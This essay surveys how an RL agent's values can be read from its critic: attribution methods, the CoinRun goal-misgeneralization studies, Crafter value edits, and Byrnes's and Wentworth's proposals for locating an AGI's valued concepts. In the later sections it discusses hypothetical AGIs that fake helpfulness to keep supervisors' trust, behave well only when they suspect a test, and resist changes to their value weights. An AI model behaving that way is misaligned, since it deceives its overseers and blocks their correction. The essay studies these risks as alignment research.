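Byrnes suggests that if someone flips quickly between the two descriptions, learning will also pull their values together, because the critic treats each thought as the outcome of the one before. Under the temporal-difference rule with γ = 1 and no reward, moving from the resolution to the noise gives an error of −4 − 4 = −8. With α = 0.1, the value of keeping a resolution falls from 4 to 3.2, that of the gym falls from 1 to 0.2, and that of the noise, which was only slightly in mind, falls to −5.16. Moving back gives an error of about +7.3, which raises the noise to −4.4 and the gym to 0.9. Resolutions now appeal to the man less and noise bothers him less,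 but neither change has a cause in the outside world.

### Dividing a score among concepts

An observer who can run the critic herself can switch off "being praised" in its input, leave "helping" on and read the score, without waiting for one to occur without the other. The three critics in the earlier table give scores of 1, 0 and 0.5, which immediately show how each one divides value between helping and being praised.

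The answer is less certain with a deep network, because it was never trained on helping without praise and its score for the edited thought could be an accident of how it extrapolates. Even an accidental score would matter if the agent ever helped someone while nobody was watching, but only if the real situation produced the same internal activity as the edit.

Removing one concept at a time can also mislead when concepts interact. Suppose a thought scores 1 if it contains a paid job, an inheritance, or both. When both are present, removing either one leaves the score at 1, so neither seems to matter. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among participants, deal with this case. The observer starts from a baseline, adds the concepts one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much each concept changes the score. The job adds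 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its share is 0.5, and the inheritance's share is the same.

The shares always add up to the difference between the thought's score and the baseline's, but they can fail to show how the concepts interact. In negative patterning, the light contributes +1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so its share is 0, and so is the tone's. Two concepts that never affected the score would also get 0 each. The full calculation also takes a lot of computation, because twenty concepts have about a million combinations to score, so researchers usually sample some of the orders. Researchers have used a related method to trace a game-playing agent's value estimates to what it saw. An observer can't use any of these methods to learn what an isolated concept refers to.

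The baseline can change the answer even in the simplest critic. If V is a sum, concept i's share is wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), where bᵢ is its activity in the baseline. Here are the shares for the thought of the noisy gym, measured from an empty thought and from the thought of the resolution:

| Concept | Share, starting from an empty thought | Share, starting from the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| the gym | +1 | 0 |
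| keeping a resolution | 0 | −4 |
| noise, cold and smell | −5 | −4 |
| **Total change in score** | **−4** | **−8** |

The resolution has no effect in the first column, but in the second its absence lowers the thought's value as much as the noise does. Both columns are correct. The first breaks down what is in the thought, while the second shows why the man no longer likes a plan he liked a moment ago.

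The result also depends on what the observer puts in place of a missing concept. Some versions of the method fill the gap with whatever usually accompanies the remaining concepts. Suppose half of an agent's thoughts contain both helping and praise and the rest contain neither, so the average score is 0.5. Adding helping first raises the score to 1, because the method assumes that praise comes with it, and adding praise afterwards changes nothing. In the other order, praise gets the whole increase. Averaged over the two orders, each concept's share is 0.25 for all three critics in the earlier table. To find out whether the agent would help unseen, the observer has to switch praise off and keep it off, even though the agent has never had a thought of helping without praise.

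## A game agent whose value estimates were traced to what it saw

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps from left to right, avoids enemies and circular saws, and collects a coin at the end of the level. Software generates a new level each time, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. Two studies from the early 2020s made the game a standard example for people who want to read an agent's goals. One traced a critic's value estimates to objects on the screen. In the other, researchers moved the coin, and their agents ran past it.

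### From the screen to a value estimate

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained a neural network on CoinRun for about 2 billion time steps. At each step the network receives one 64 by 64 pixel image and outputs ten numbers. Nine are the actor's output and set the probabilities of the agent's possible actions, and the tenth is the critic's value estimate. The only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, which finishes the level. If the bonus counts as 1, the value is the probability that the agent will reach the coin, reduced slightly for delay. With a discount factor of 0.999, a coin that the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps has a value of about 0.9.

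The researchers worked with the third of the network's five image-processing layers because they found the others much harder to interpret. This layer has 32 channels, each responding to certain visual patterns wherever they appear on the screen.

They first divided the value estimate among the channels and screen positions. A simple way to do this is to multiply each channel's activity by the critic's sensitivity to it, meaning how fast the value changes as that activity rises. But when features interact, the shares can add up to the wrong total. Suppose the value is the product of two features, a coin and a clear path to it, and both have an activity of 1. The value is 1 and its sensitivity to each feature is also 1, so each feature gets a share of 1 and the shares add up to 2.

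The researchers used a method called integrated gradients, which raises all the activities together from zero to their actual levels and averages the sensitivity along the way:

share of feature i = aᵢ × (average of ∂V/∂aᵢ on the way from 0 to a)

Here aᵢ is the feature's activity. In the example, the sensitivity to the coin rises from 0 to 1 as the path's activity rises, so the average sensitivity is 0.5. Each feature gets 0.5, as it would with Shapley values, and the total is correct. In general, the shares add up to the difference between the value of the actual image and the value with the whole layer set to zero. The researchers approximated the average from ten points.

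Next, the researchers reduced the 32 channels to a handful of features. They calculated the shares for a few thousand game images and arranged them in a table, with a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to find a few weighted groups of channels that could roughly reproduce the table. This technique can't handle negative numbers, so they entered the positive and negative shares separately. Most groups consisted almost entirely of one channel. The researchers labelled each group with what they saw in the image patches that activated it most strongly, such as "coin" or "enemy moving left".

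The last step was to draw the results on the game image. Each feature had its own colour, and larger patches showed larger effects. One copy of the image showed where features raised the value estimate, and another showed where they lowered it. A viewer could step through a whole game this way.

### Good news, bad news and false alarms

Coins usually raised the value estimate, while enemies and saws usually lowered it. The agent failed about 1 level in 200, and the display generally helped the researchers see why. In one failure, a moving enemy hid a saw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far to the right and couldn't avoid the saw when it reappeared. In another, the platform where the agent was about to land dropped below the edge of the screen, and the agent didn't move far enough to reach it. The network has no memory, so an object out of view can't affect its choice.

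The researchers also searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted, and found two false detections. In one, the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall, and the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. In the other, the saw feature responded to the agent itself, crouching against a mottled background, and the value fell from 94% to 85%.

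Some shares had the wrong sign. The saw feature sometimes raised the value at one position and lowered it at the position next to it. Hilton and colleagues suspected that this came from correlations in the game, such as a coin and a long wall both appearing at the end of every level. If seeing the end should add 2 percentage points to the value, the critic could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both pairs give the same total, as with the values of helping and being praised.

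### Blinding the agent to a feature

To check their labels, the researchers edited the network so that one feature no longer reached the next layer. If v is the feature's direction among the 32 channels and a is the activity at some position, the next layer receives

a − v(v·a)/‖v‖²

which is a with its component along v removed. Because most features were nearly single channels, this was much like disconnecting one channel. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and counted what the agent had hit when it failed:

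| Version | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original network, saws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the saw feature made the agent run into saws about 34 times as often and left its other skills intact. Collisions with right-moving enemies rose in the third row, perhaps because enemies can turn round. The agent without the saw feature still did much better than an agent facing invisible saws, so the network must have had other ways of detecting saws. The researchers could not make the agent more than about 50% blind to saws without damaging its other abilities. A display of the main features can therefore omit much of what the network uses.

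Collisions are also evidence more about the actor than about the critic. The two share the edited layer, so the test shows that a feature found through the critic's value estimate also guided the agent's movements. The researchers made these edits for saws and left-moving enemies but not for the coin.

### Varied levels and readable features

Training on many levels was essential for finding features that a person could interpret. Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to arise when, and only when, the training examples vary enough in the relevant respect. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the layer they could interpret located objects. A network trained on only a few levels can do well by memorising irrelevant details, such as a background object that appears a certain number of steps before the end.

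They trained two networks on each of several numbers of levels, and two researchers independently judged how many features made sense. These are the averages:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is large, but the judgements were rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other only 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped collecting judgements once the trend looked clear. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven". If the hypothesis is right, it is a problem for *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applied attribution methods to five CoinRun agents trained on only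 ten levels.

In the 2020 study, the level layouts varied, but the coin was always at the end. Under the researchers' hypothesis, there was little reason to expect a feature that would recognise a coin anywhere else.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random, reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what earned it reward in training.

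Because an agent may bump into the coin by accident, the researchers worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it slightly less often, so the coin may have weakly attracted them. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels with a different baseline, which its agent beat by 3.63%. The paper notes that this margin could simply reflect the agent's skill at staying alive.

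The team also tested the network that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it ran past the coin too. That network had trained on a slightly different version of the game, so more than the coin's position had changed. Even so, the critic's positive response to coins did not mean the agent would go and get one.

Agents missed the coin far less often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. This is an easy fix for a programmer who already suspects that position is the problem.

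Another game in Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests, but not for collecting the keys they needed to open them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers tested the agents with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Some even tried to reach the pictures of the keys they were already carrying, which were displayed in the corner of the screen.

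### A critic that valued the wall

Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned in CoinRun by comparing its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels the value was most sensitive to. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they warn that such maps are hard to interpret and that the coin may have had some influence.

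They then changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training. An agent that followed those values would have stayed there or come back, but in all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going through it. The critic had apparently learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

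The agent's training helps explain this disagreement. A level ended as soon as the agent touched the coin, so neither the actor nor the critic had experienced the far side of the wall. Moving right had always worked well, and the actor had never learned to stop. The agent also didn't use its critic to choose moves. If it had used the critic to compare imagined moves, it might have stopped at the wall.

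A low value for a coin in mid-level is not necessarily a mistake, just as a weak chess player can be right to give a low value to a winning position they would probably fail to win. If an agent runs past seven in ten such coins, an accurate critic should value those levels at about 0.3 before discounting, even when the coin is in plain view. The high value at an end wall with no coin is more clearly an error, because the agent will probably earn nothing there. An observer who wants to know what an agent will pursue has to remember that the critic's forecast already depends on the actor's habits.

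In these agents the actor and critic shared most of one network. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the actor and critic separate networks, trained them on Procgen, a collection of games that includes CoinRun, and measured what information each network kept. Compared with a shared network, the critic's network held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's held 20% less. The critic's network also held 48% less information about which action the agent had just taken, while the actor's held 23% more. This specialisation appeared in all the algorithms and sets of tasks they studied. A separate critic may therefore respond to details of familiar levels that have little effect on what the actor does.

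### Could the training levels have revealed the error?

The coin and the wall always appeared together on ordinary training levels, so the critic's total value could not have revealed the error there. Attribution could have raised a suspicion because it divides that total between the two. The 2020 study mentioned that coins and long walls always occur together, but as a possible reason for odd signs in the attribution, not as a warning about the agent's goal.

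An observer could have learned more by editing the images. If she removed the coin from a picture of the end of a level and the value stayed high, she would know the critic was responding to something else. Langosco and colleagues made essentially this comparison, which needs no new levels.

An observer would learn much less about the actor from the same edit. An agent that wanted coins but couldn't see one should still run right, because coins had always been there. To tell it apart from an agent that just runs right, the observer has to put the coin somewhere else, such as on a ledge behind the agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels "distinguishing" if they separate the intended goal from a substitute. It also scores agents on the substitute goal, which was not used to train them, to check that they are pursuing it and have not merely lost their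 skills.

The label "coin" may have contributed to the problem. When the moved-coin study applied the 2020 display to levels with a moved coin, the coin generally no longer raised the value estimate. But the study also selected the features again from the new levels, so a weaker coin feature could have dropped out of the display. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) trained CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, and its results suggest that an agent's internal state may not represent the coin at all. Perhaps the 2020 coin feature responded to a coin beside a wall, which would reconcile the two findings. The label "coin" would then have fit every training image but been a poor description in levels with a moved coin.

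Reading the actor can work better if it is simple enough. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that people can read directly, unlike a large neural network. In training, the goal stayed in one corner of a small grid and a patch of lava stayed in one place. The agent solved this task reliably, but its tree showed that it had not learned to look for the goal. After training with varied positions, it could solve randomised grids as well.

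Another approach is to predict an agent's preferences from its training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find one coloured shape in a maze, or two in order. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Giving each object a single score per agent was enough to predict which object the agent reached first more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour. In an earlier maze by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained on a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

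Agents often kept their first-stage preferences after the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, such as a colour, agents came to value the new goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. This resembles Kamin's blocking effect, and theories of animal learning partly inspired Brown and Young's predictive model. Brown and Young measured only behaviour, so we don't know whether the values assigned by the agents' critics reflected the same preferences.

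### Editing the scene in Crafter

A more recent study applies the editing approach to a critic in a richer game, Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and eventually mines a diamond. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 for each point of health it gains or loses. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained an agent for 10 billion steps, then changed one part of a scene at a time and read the critic's new value. They decided in advance how the values should be ordered if the critic had learned the rules of the game, then counted how often the values followed that order.

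| Expected result | Scenes with that result |
|---|---|
| A diamond and an iron pickaxe together have a higher value than either alone or neither | 96% |
| Iron and a stone pickaxe together have a higher value than either alone or neither | 88% |
| A ripe plant has a higher value than an unripe one | 99% |
| Water in view matters most when the agent is weak and thirsty | 82% |
| A cow in view matters most when the agent is weak and hungry | 83% |

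A critic that ordered values at random would pass the first two tests only a quarter of the time. The diamond result is what we would hope for from a CoinRun critic that had learned about coins, since the value depended on whether the agent could collect the diamond. Crafter generates a new map each time, so its agent could not rely on a diamond always being in the same place.

The critic had also learned to use the agent's possessions as a shortcut. Each achievement is rewarded only once and the agent has no memory, but the tools and materials it carries indicate how many rewards it has already received. When the researchers swapped the possessions from early and late in a game, the late ones lowered the value in both scenes in 89% of games. The effect of a pickaxe therefore depends on the scene. It raises the value of a scene that contains a diamond, but elsewhere it may lower the value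 because it indicates progress. In scenes with ordinary stone, this lowering effect usually outweighs a wooden pickaxe's usefulness for collecting the stone.

The agent ended 69% of its games by walking into lava. Just before it did so, the critic's value was negative in 72% of cases, and food, water or energy was nearly always low. The rewards are enough to explain this behavior, which Naderi and colleagues liken to depression. Losing a health point now and regaining it 50 steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about −0.04, while death in lava carries no penalty. When they trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava and collected diamonds more often. The critic's values on ordinary maps pointed to the problem because the problem came from the reward itself. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct, and the coin's fixed position hid the error.

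The main results come from a single training run. The researchers also took the diamond, iron and plant scenes from moments just before the agent collected the object, so the high scores apply to objects within reach. When they removed a diamond, they replaced it with stone, which the agent can mine, so even this careful edit changed more than one thing.

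## The "human flourishing" example and the naming of a valued concept

The CoinRun label "coin" may have fitted only coins beside a wall, even though coins have a fixed appearance. An observer of an AGI would want to find concepts such as kindness or power, which have no fixed appearance. Byrnes works through a case of this kind in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). He aims to give an AGI a motive by finding one of its concepts and raising that concept's value. Someone who only wants to read the AGI's motives also has to work out what the concept refers to, because a high value means little until they know that.

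### From loving the moon to human flourishing

Byrnes starts with the example of a woman who hears the person she most admires say that the moon is wonderful. This makes such an impression on her that she comes to love the moon too. She gazes at it, collects moon-themed trading cards and perhaps volunteers as an astronaut. According to Byrnes, she does all this because her critic now assigns a high value to the moon, and the thought of doing each of these things includes the moon.

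She would also be horrified by a villain's plan to blow up the moon, even though that thought also includes the moon. Byrnes suggests that she pictures the moon as present and then absent, and that the valence reflects the change, somewhat like a temporal-difference error. If the moon is worth +5, going from moon to no moon gives 0 − 5 = −5. The same arithmetic makes the thought of clearing a debt attractive without a separate concept of "getting out of debt", since going from −5 to 0 is a gain of 5. Byrnes says he is still unsure of the details.

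Byrnes doesn't expect her to stop valuing the moon even if she realises that the moon by itself can't be good or bad. When she reflects on what to do with her life, her critic scores those thoughts too, and her reasons have to end in something that just appeals to her or doesn't.

The plan for an AGI works much like Herd's button. Once the AGI has learned a concept of human flourishing from human language, developers find the units that carry it and set their value very high. They might set every other value to zero, but an agent that assigned no value to charging its battery would have to work out each time how charging helps people flourish. Byrnes would probably let the old values fade while useful habits acquired values of their own. Developers would have to make the edit after the AGI understands flourishing but before it is able and willing to resist, and Byrnes hopes there will be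 a gap between those two points.

Byrnes chose "human flourishing" partly because people can recognise examples of it. He considered "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. But he has no idea what that would look like, and the things most similar to it in his mind are philosophical blog posts.

### Finding the units

The simplest procedure is to play videos to the AGI and record which units are active when a character says "human flourishing". Alternatively, people could label videos second by second and train a thought assessor to predict the labels from the AGI's internal activity. Byrnes expects such an assessor to respond mostly to the concept of flourishing, and somewhat to related ones such as happiness, love and wisdom.

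He acknowledges that the units might instead stand for "someone saying the words 'human flourishing'", or for "someone saying those words in a YouTube video". If developers raised the value of the wrong concept, they could end up with an AGI that wanted to hear the phrase as often as possible.

Searching by the phrase "human flourishing" may favour the wrong unit. Suppose characters say the phrase in 100 clips. A unit that responds to the sound of the words is active in all 100, while the unit for flourishing is active in only 80, because in the other 20 the AGI is attending to something else. An observer who picks the closest match will pick the unit for the sound. Labelling scenes of people doing well would avoid this, but then a unit for cheerful crowds might match best. Byrnes's suggested labels mark good examples of flourishing, spoken uses of the phrase, or both, so an assessor that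 learned them perfectly would respond to either.

### Test cases that separate the candidates

Byrnes proposes further checks on any candidate, such as studying when its units are active and what they connect to. To be useful, the test cases have to differ from the original clips, in which all three candidates would be active. These four would separate them:

| Test case | Human flourishing | Someone saying the words | Someone saying them in a video |
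|---|---|---|---|
| A video of a thriving town, without the phrase | active | inactive | inactive |
| A video of someone explaining the idea in another language the AGI knows | active | inactive | inactive |
| A video of a race won by a horse called Human Flourishing | mostly inactive | active | active |
| A visitor using the phrase in conversation with the AGI | active | active | inactive |

The last case works only if the AGI can tell a visitor from a recording. Byrnes thinks it is particularly important that the AGI sees the real world as real and videos as not real. That might require some training in a robot body, which could put a careful developer at a disadvantage.

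A video of a prisoner saying "there is no human flourishing here" would be a poor test. The AGI has to think of flourishing to understand him, so the units that represent it should be active even though nobody in the scene is flourishing. An observer therefore can't tell from their activity what the AGI believes about the scene.

Some alternatives are harder to rule out. For example, a unit might respond to people who appear to be flourishing. The observer could show a seemingly idyllic village, then reveal that guards are forcing everyone to smile. A unit that tracked appearances would stay the same, while one that tracked how the villagers were really doing would probably change.

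Labelled videos cannot distinguish "flourishing" from "what well-informed people would call flourishing", because the two agree whenever the labellers are right. The two concepts could still lead to different plans, since an AGI that valued the second might try to change how people use the word. Labelled videos also cannot settle cases that people disagree about, such as whether a human mind copied into a computer can flourish.

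### The first-person problem

To make an AGI value being helpful, developers would need to find its concept "I am being sincerely helpful". This goal might seem safer than having the AGI pursue human flourishing as it understands it, but videos are much less useful for finding the concept. A clip of Alice helping Bob shows the AGI someone else's behaviour. Byrnes calls the difficulty of getting from such examples to the AGI's own intentions the first-person problem.

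Without very good interpretability, the only way to find the concept would be to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful and note which units are active. Suppose it does 1,000 jobs and its supervisors label 950 of them helpful. The units whose activity best matches the labels may stand for helping if the AGI is sincere, but they may stand for "my supervisors will be pleased" if it is only trying to keep its supervisors' trust. The jobs and labels could be identical in both cases, and raising the value of the concept of pleasing supervisors would strengthen the motive the developers feared. Labels for honesty have the same weakness, because supervisors can label only the lies they catch, and an AGI might learn to avoid getting caught.

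Byrnes compares this to two novels that have the same words up to page 72. A character is kind throughout one novel, but page 72 of the other reveals that she has been a villain all along. A reader couldn't tell from the earlier pages which novel they were reading.

A reader of Byrnes's work suggested showing the AGI labelled videos of itself, so that it could define being honest as acting in ways human viewers would call honest. This would help it connect the examples with itself, but a lie that viewers didn't detect could still count as honest. Another reader thought that an AGI that disapproved of Alice deceiving Bob, and saw that it resembled Alice, would disapprove of its own deception. Byrnes replied that an AGI could, without contradicting itself, think deception is bad when Alice does it and good when it does the same. An AGI that wanted to follow human norms would probably make the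 connection, but someone would first have to make it want that.

Developers could also tempt the AGI when it thinks nobody is watching. This would catch a careless pretender, but a pretender that suspected it was being tested would behave well. Byrnes later wrote a series of essays on how people model themselves, partly to look for a solution. He ended up with a vague idea and little hope that it would work.

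### Wentworth's pointers problem

Even a concept with good examples may not match anything outside the mind that holds it. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, explains why in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about trees, friends and other people's happiness, all of which are latent variables that a mind infers to make sense of raw data from the senses. Wentworth asks which things in the world, or in another mind's model, correspond to these variables, and what it would mean for them to correspond.

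He starts with an ideal agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

E[u(Z)]

Z stands for the latent variables, u(Z) is how good their actual state is by the agent's standards, and E is the average over what the agent thinks Z might be. One of Wentworth's examples is someone who went missing ten years ago. Suppose he is a woman's friend, and it would be worth 10 to her if he were living happily somewhere and 0 if he weren't. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that he is, her estimate is 0.4 × 10 = 4. A forged letter from him might convince her that the chance is 90%, which would raise her estimate to 9 without changing anything for him. She wants her friend to be happy, but an AI that tried to raise her estimate could do it by sending forged letters.

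This requires a fact about the friend that her estimate could get wrong. A man who wants ghosts to be happy also wants them to actually be happy, not just to believe it himself. But if there are no ghosts, nothing could give him what he wants. An AI that used his model of the world would make bad predictions, and a better model would have no variable for ghosts.

Wentworth was writing about an AI that tries to learn human values. In a valence readout, the variables belong to the AGI's model, and the other model is the observer's. A highly valued unit might stand for something the observer also has a concept for, such as trees. It might also stand for something real that the observer has never thought of. Wentworth compares this to snow for someone who grew up in a desert, who could learn the concept by seeing some. An observer who tested such a unit against a list of human words would probably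 report the nearest word and not notice the difference. If the unit stood for something that doesn't exist, such as a ghost, the observer could not show the AGI a real example.

A follow-up also called *The Pointers Problem* (2021) noted that readers had confused several related problems. One useful distinction is between whether an AGI has a counterpart to a human concept and whether anyone can find it. An AGI could have almost exactly the human concept of flourishing, and observers could still attach the name to the wrong units.

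Wentworth hopes that different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts because the concepts are useful for prediction. For example, bright light outside someone's house is good evidence of bright light outside their office, so any mind that has to predict light levels has reason to form the concept of "daytime". Byrnes is less optimistic, but he sees a faint hint of hope in computers' ability to learn to translate between languages without paired texts. Perhaps an observer could similarly match an AGI's world model to a labelled one by comparing how their concepts connect. He expects a fuzzy match at best, with gaps on both sides. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes Wentworth's later work for still lacking concrete examples worked out with enough precision.

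Language models offer some evidence that sharing words is not enough to share concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the kinds of properties, such as sensory or social ones, that people and 21 language models associate with abstract words. The best model's answers had an average correlation of about 0.37 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.97 between people. These figures concern what the models wrote, not the concepts inside them, and two minds can associate different things with a word and still apply it to the same cases. The gap still weakens Byrnes's assumption that an AGI that had seen enough human language would certainly have the human concept.

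### When a concept splits

New knowledge can make a previously clear concept ambiguous. Before Galileo saw moons around Jupiter in 1610, someone who loved the moon had never had to consider whether she loved that particular object or moons in general. Her critic assigned a value to "the moon", but that value didn't distinguish between the two.

Byrnes expects the same to happen to human flourishing, which he describes as a loose bundle of associations. Suppose the concept's activity depends on four of them, with invented weights of 0.3 for people being content, 0.3 for being healthy, 0.2 for having human bodies and 0.2 for running their own lives. In a thriving town today these occur together, but an AGI that considered new technology could plan futures in which they don't:

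| Imagined future | What is missing | Activity of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| A thriving town like today's | nothing | 1.0 |
| Free, contented people who have moved into machines | human bodies | 0.8 |
| Contented people whose society the AGI never lets change | running their own lives | 0.8 |
| Happy characters in a computer game | human bodies and running their own lives | 0.6 |

The critic would give the second and third futures the same score, although many people would find one far worse than the other. The game is a poor match, but the AGI would choose it if it thought it could achieve only 0.5 with real people. Byrnes says this is one way the plan could lead to human extinction. An observer could name the concept correctly on every video and still not foresee this outcome.

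Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could detect when an AGI's concepts are breaking down in this way, but he has no good answer for what should happen next. The program could force any such thought to have negative valence, so that the AGI dropped the plan. If this happened too often, the AGI would get nothing done, and its developers would be tempted to weaken the rule until it did. The program could instead pause the AGI and ask people to assign a value, but Byrnes doubts they could understand the thoughts or keep up with the requests.

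An AGI that wanted to ask for guidance could explain the problem to its supervisors itself. But "asking for guidance" is also a learned concept with its own difficult cases, such as a drunk supervisor or a leading question.

### Byrnes's estimate and his critics

Byrnes gives no probability that the plan would work. In 2023 he said he didn't know whether it would lead to a good future, meaning one much better than today's world, though not the best possible. He called it the least bad plan he knew of for a case where someone published a dangerous brain-like algorithm tomorrow. He was more hopeful than the researcher Nate Soares, who, as Byrnes read him, put the chance of missing the intended goal entirely at 90% or more. In a text he last revised in January 2026, Byrnes describes himself as mildly sceptical but says he goes back and forth. He is uncertain partly because no human or animal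 has ever had motives like these, so he has nothing to compare the AGI with.

He had argued that the AGI wouldn't trick itself into believing people were flourishing. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't choose to believe it was a paper circle taped to her ceiling, because she would judge that plan by her present values, and it does nothing for the real moon. A commenter replied that people do much the same thing all the time. Some bodybuilders inject oil to make their arms look muscular, and people who value harmony avoid the arguments that would resolve a conflict. Someone who already thinks the paper circle is the moon will protect the paper, and may resist correction because the real moon is harder to protect.

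Byrnes replied that the commenter was conflating different failures. Developers may have raised the value of the wrong concept, the AGI may put short-term wishes ahead of long-term ones, or it may value the right thing but pursue it badly out of ignorance. He accepted that the last two happen to people and could happen to this AGI. The commenter didn't think the cases were so distinct, and insisted that an agent can't care about genuine happiness if it can't tell a real smile from a forced one. That point still holds after Byrnes's reply, and it is a good reason to include the village with the guards among the tests.

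They also disagreed about a child who loves sweets until she eats too many and feels sick. The commenter thought her appetite had been serving her health all along, though she didn't yet know it. Byrnes thought she did want lots of sweets, and that feeling sick then changed what she wanted. He focuses on present wants because an AGI's regret after releasing a plague would be no comfort. The commenter expected any attempt to lock in good values to fail, and would rather study how values mature.

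Byrnes's plan largely avoids this kind of change by setting the value of flourishing once and not letting later rewards revise it. The concept itself would still change as the AGI learned.

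## Separate critic heads for separate rewards

Byrnes's plan for human flourishing depends on someone finding the right concept among thousands of unlabelled units. Rewards are easier to identify because the programmer who writes them knows what each one is for. Byrnes therefore proposes giving the critic several outputs, called heads, and training each to predict the reward from a different innate drive. An observer could then see which drives make a thought attractive, even without knowing what the thought is about.

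### One plan and three drives

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to have several drives, perhaps including curiosity, altruism and a drive to follow norms. Suppose an AGI has drives for curiosity, approval and norm-following, and that it is considering a plan made up of a thousand unnamed concepts. The heads give these predictions:

| Drive | Head's prediction | Contribution with equal weights | Contribution with norm weight 6 |
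|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Approval | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Norm-following | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| **Total** | | **+0.9** | **−0.1** |

With equal weights, the AGI goes ahead with the plan. The observer can see that curiosity has the largest positive value and that the critic predicts some breach of norms. A critic with one output would show only the total, 0.9, which it could also show for a plan that broke no norms. The total changes sign at a norm weight of 5.5, so if the programmer raises the weight to 6, the total becomes negative and the AGI drops the plan.

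Each head learns by the usual temporal-difference rule but uses only its own reward:

δ_c = r_c + γV_c(next) − V_c(now)

Here c stands for the drive. If a way of thinking leads to a curiosity reward ten steps later, the curiosity head gradually learns to assign it a higher value, and the other heads don't. The observer can therefore connect a thought with a drive without following the steps from the thought to the reward.

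Separate heads could also distinguish agents that behave alike. Byrnes thinks much of the variation in human personality comes from differences in how strongly the innate part of the brain weights its drives. But he doesn't expect each visible trait to match one weight, since two people may be extraverted for different reasons.

### Changing the weights while the agent runs

In Byrnes's design, a simple, readable formula combines the heads' outputs, so a programmer can change a weight at any time. He calls this real-time steering. An ordinary game-playing agent changes its behaviour only gradually after its reward function changes, because it has to relearn its values. With separate heads, a new weight immediately changes the score of every plan, including plans for the distant future, much as nausea immediately makes a person's plan to eat cake later less appealing.

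Byrnes compares this to the steering wheel of a car, which has to work as soon as the driver turns it. He admits the comparison is incomplete, because a driver can see the road and an AGI's operators may not know what it is trying to do. He likes the feature but isn't sure how best to use it.

The AGI might also try to stop anyone from changing the weights. A reader of Byrnes's series wondered whether an AGI would be indifferent to such changes, as Byrnes is to cocaine, because its critic had never experienced one, but then gave a good reason to doubt this. An agent that values winning a video game will avoid a powerful new enemy even if it has never lost to that enemy, because it can foresee that losing the fight would mean losing the game. Similarly, an AGI that valued a research project could foresee that changing the weights would end it. Byrnes agreed that an AGI with goals for the future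 would want to take control of the weights, other things being equal.

### A robot with thousands of predictions

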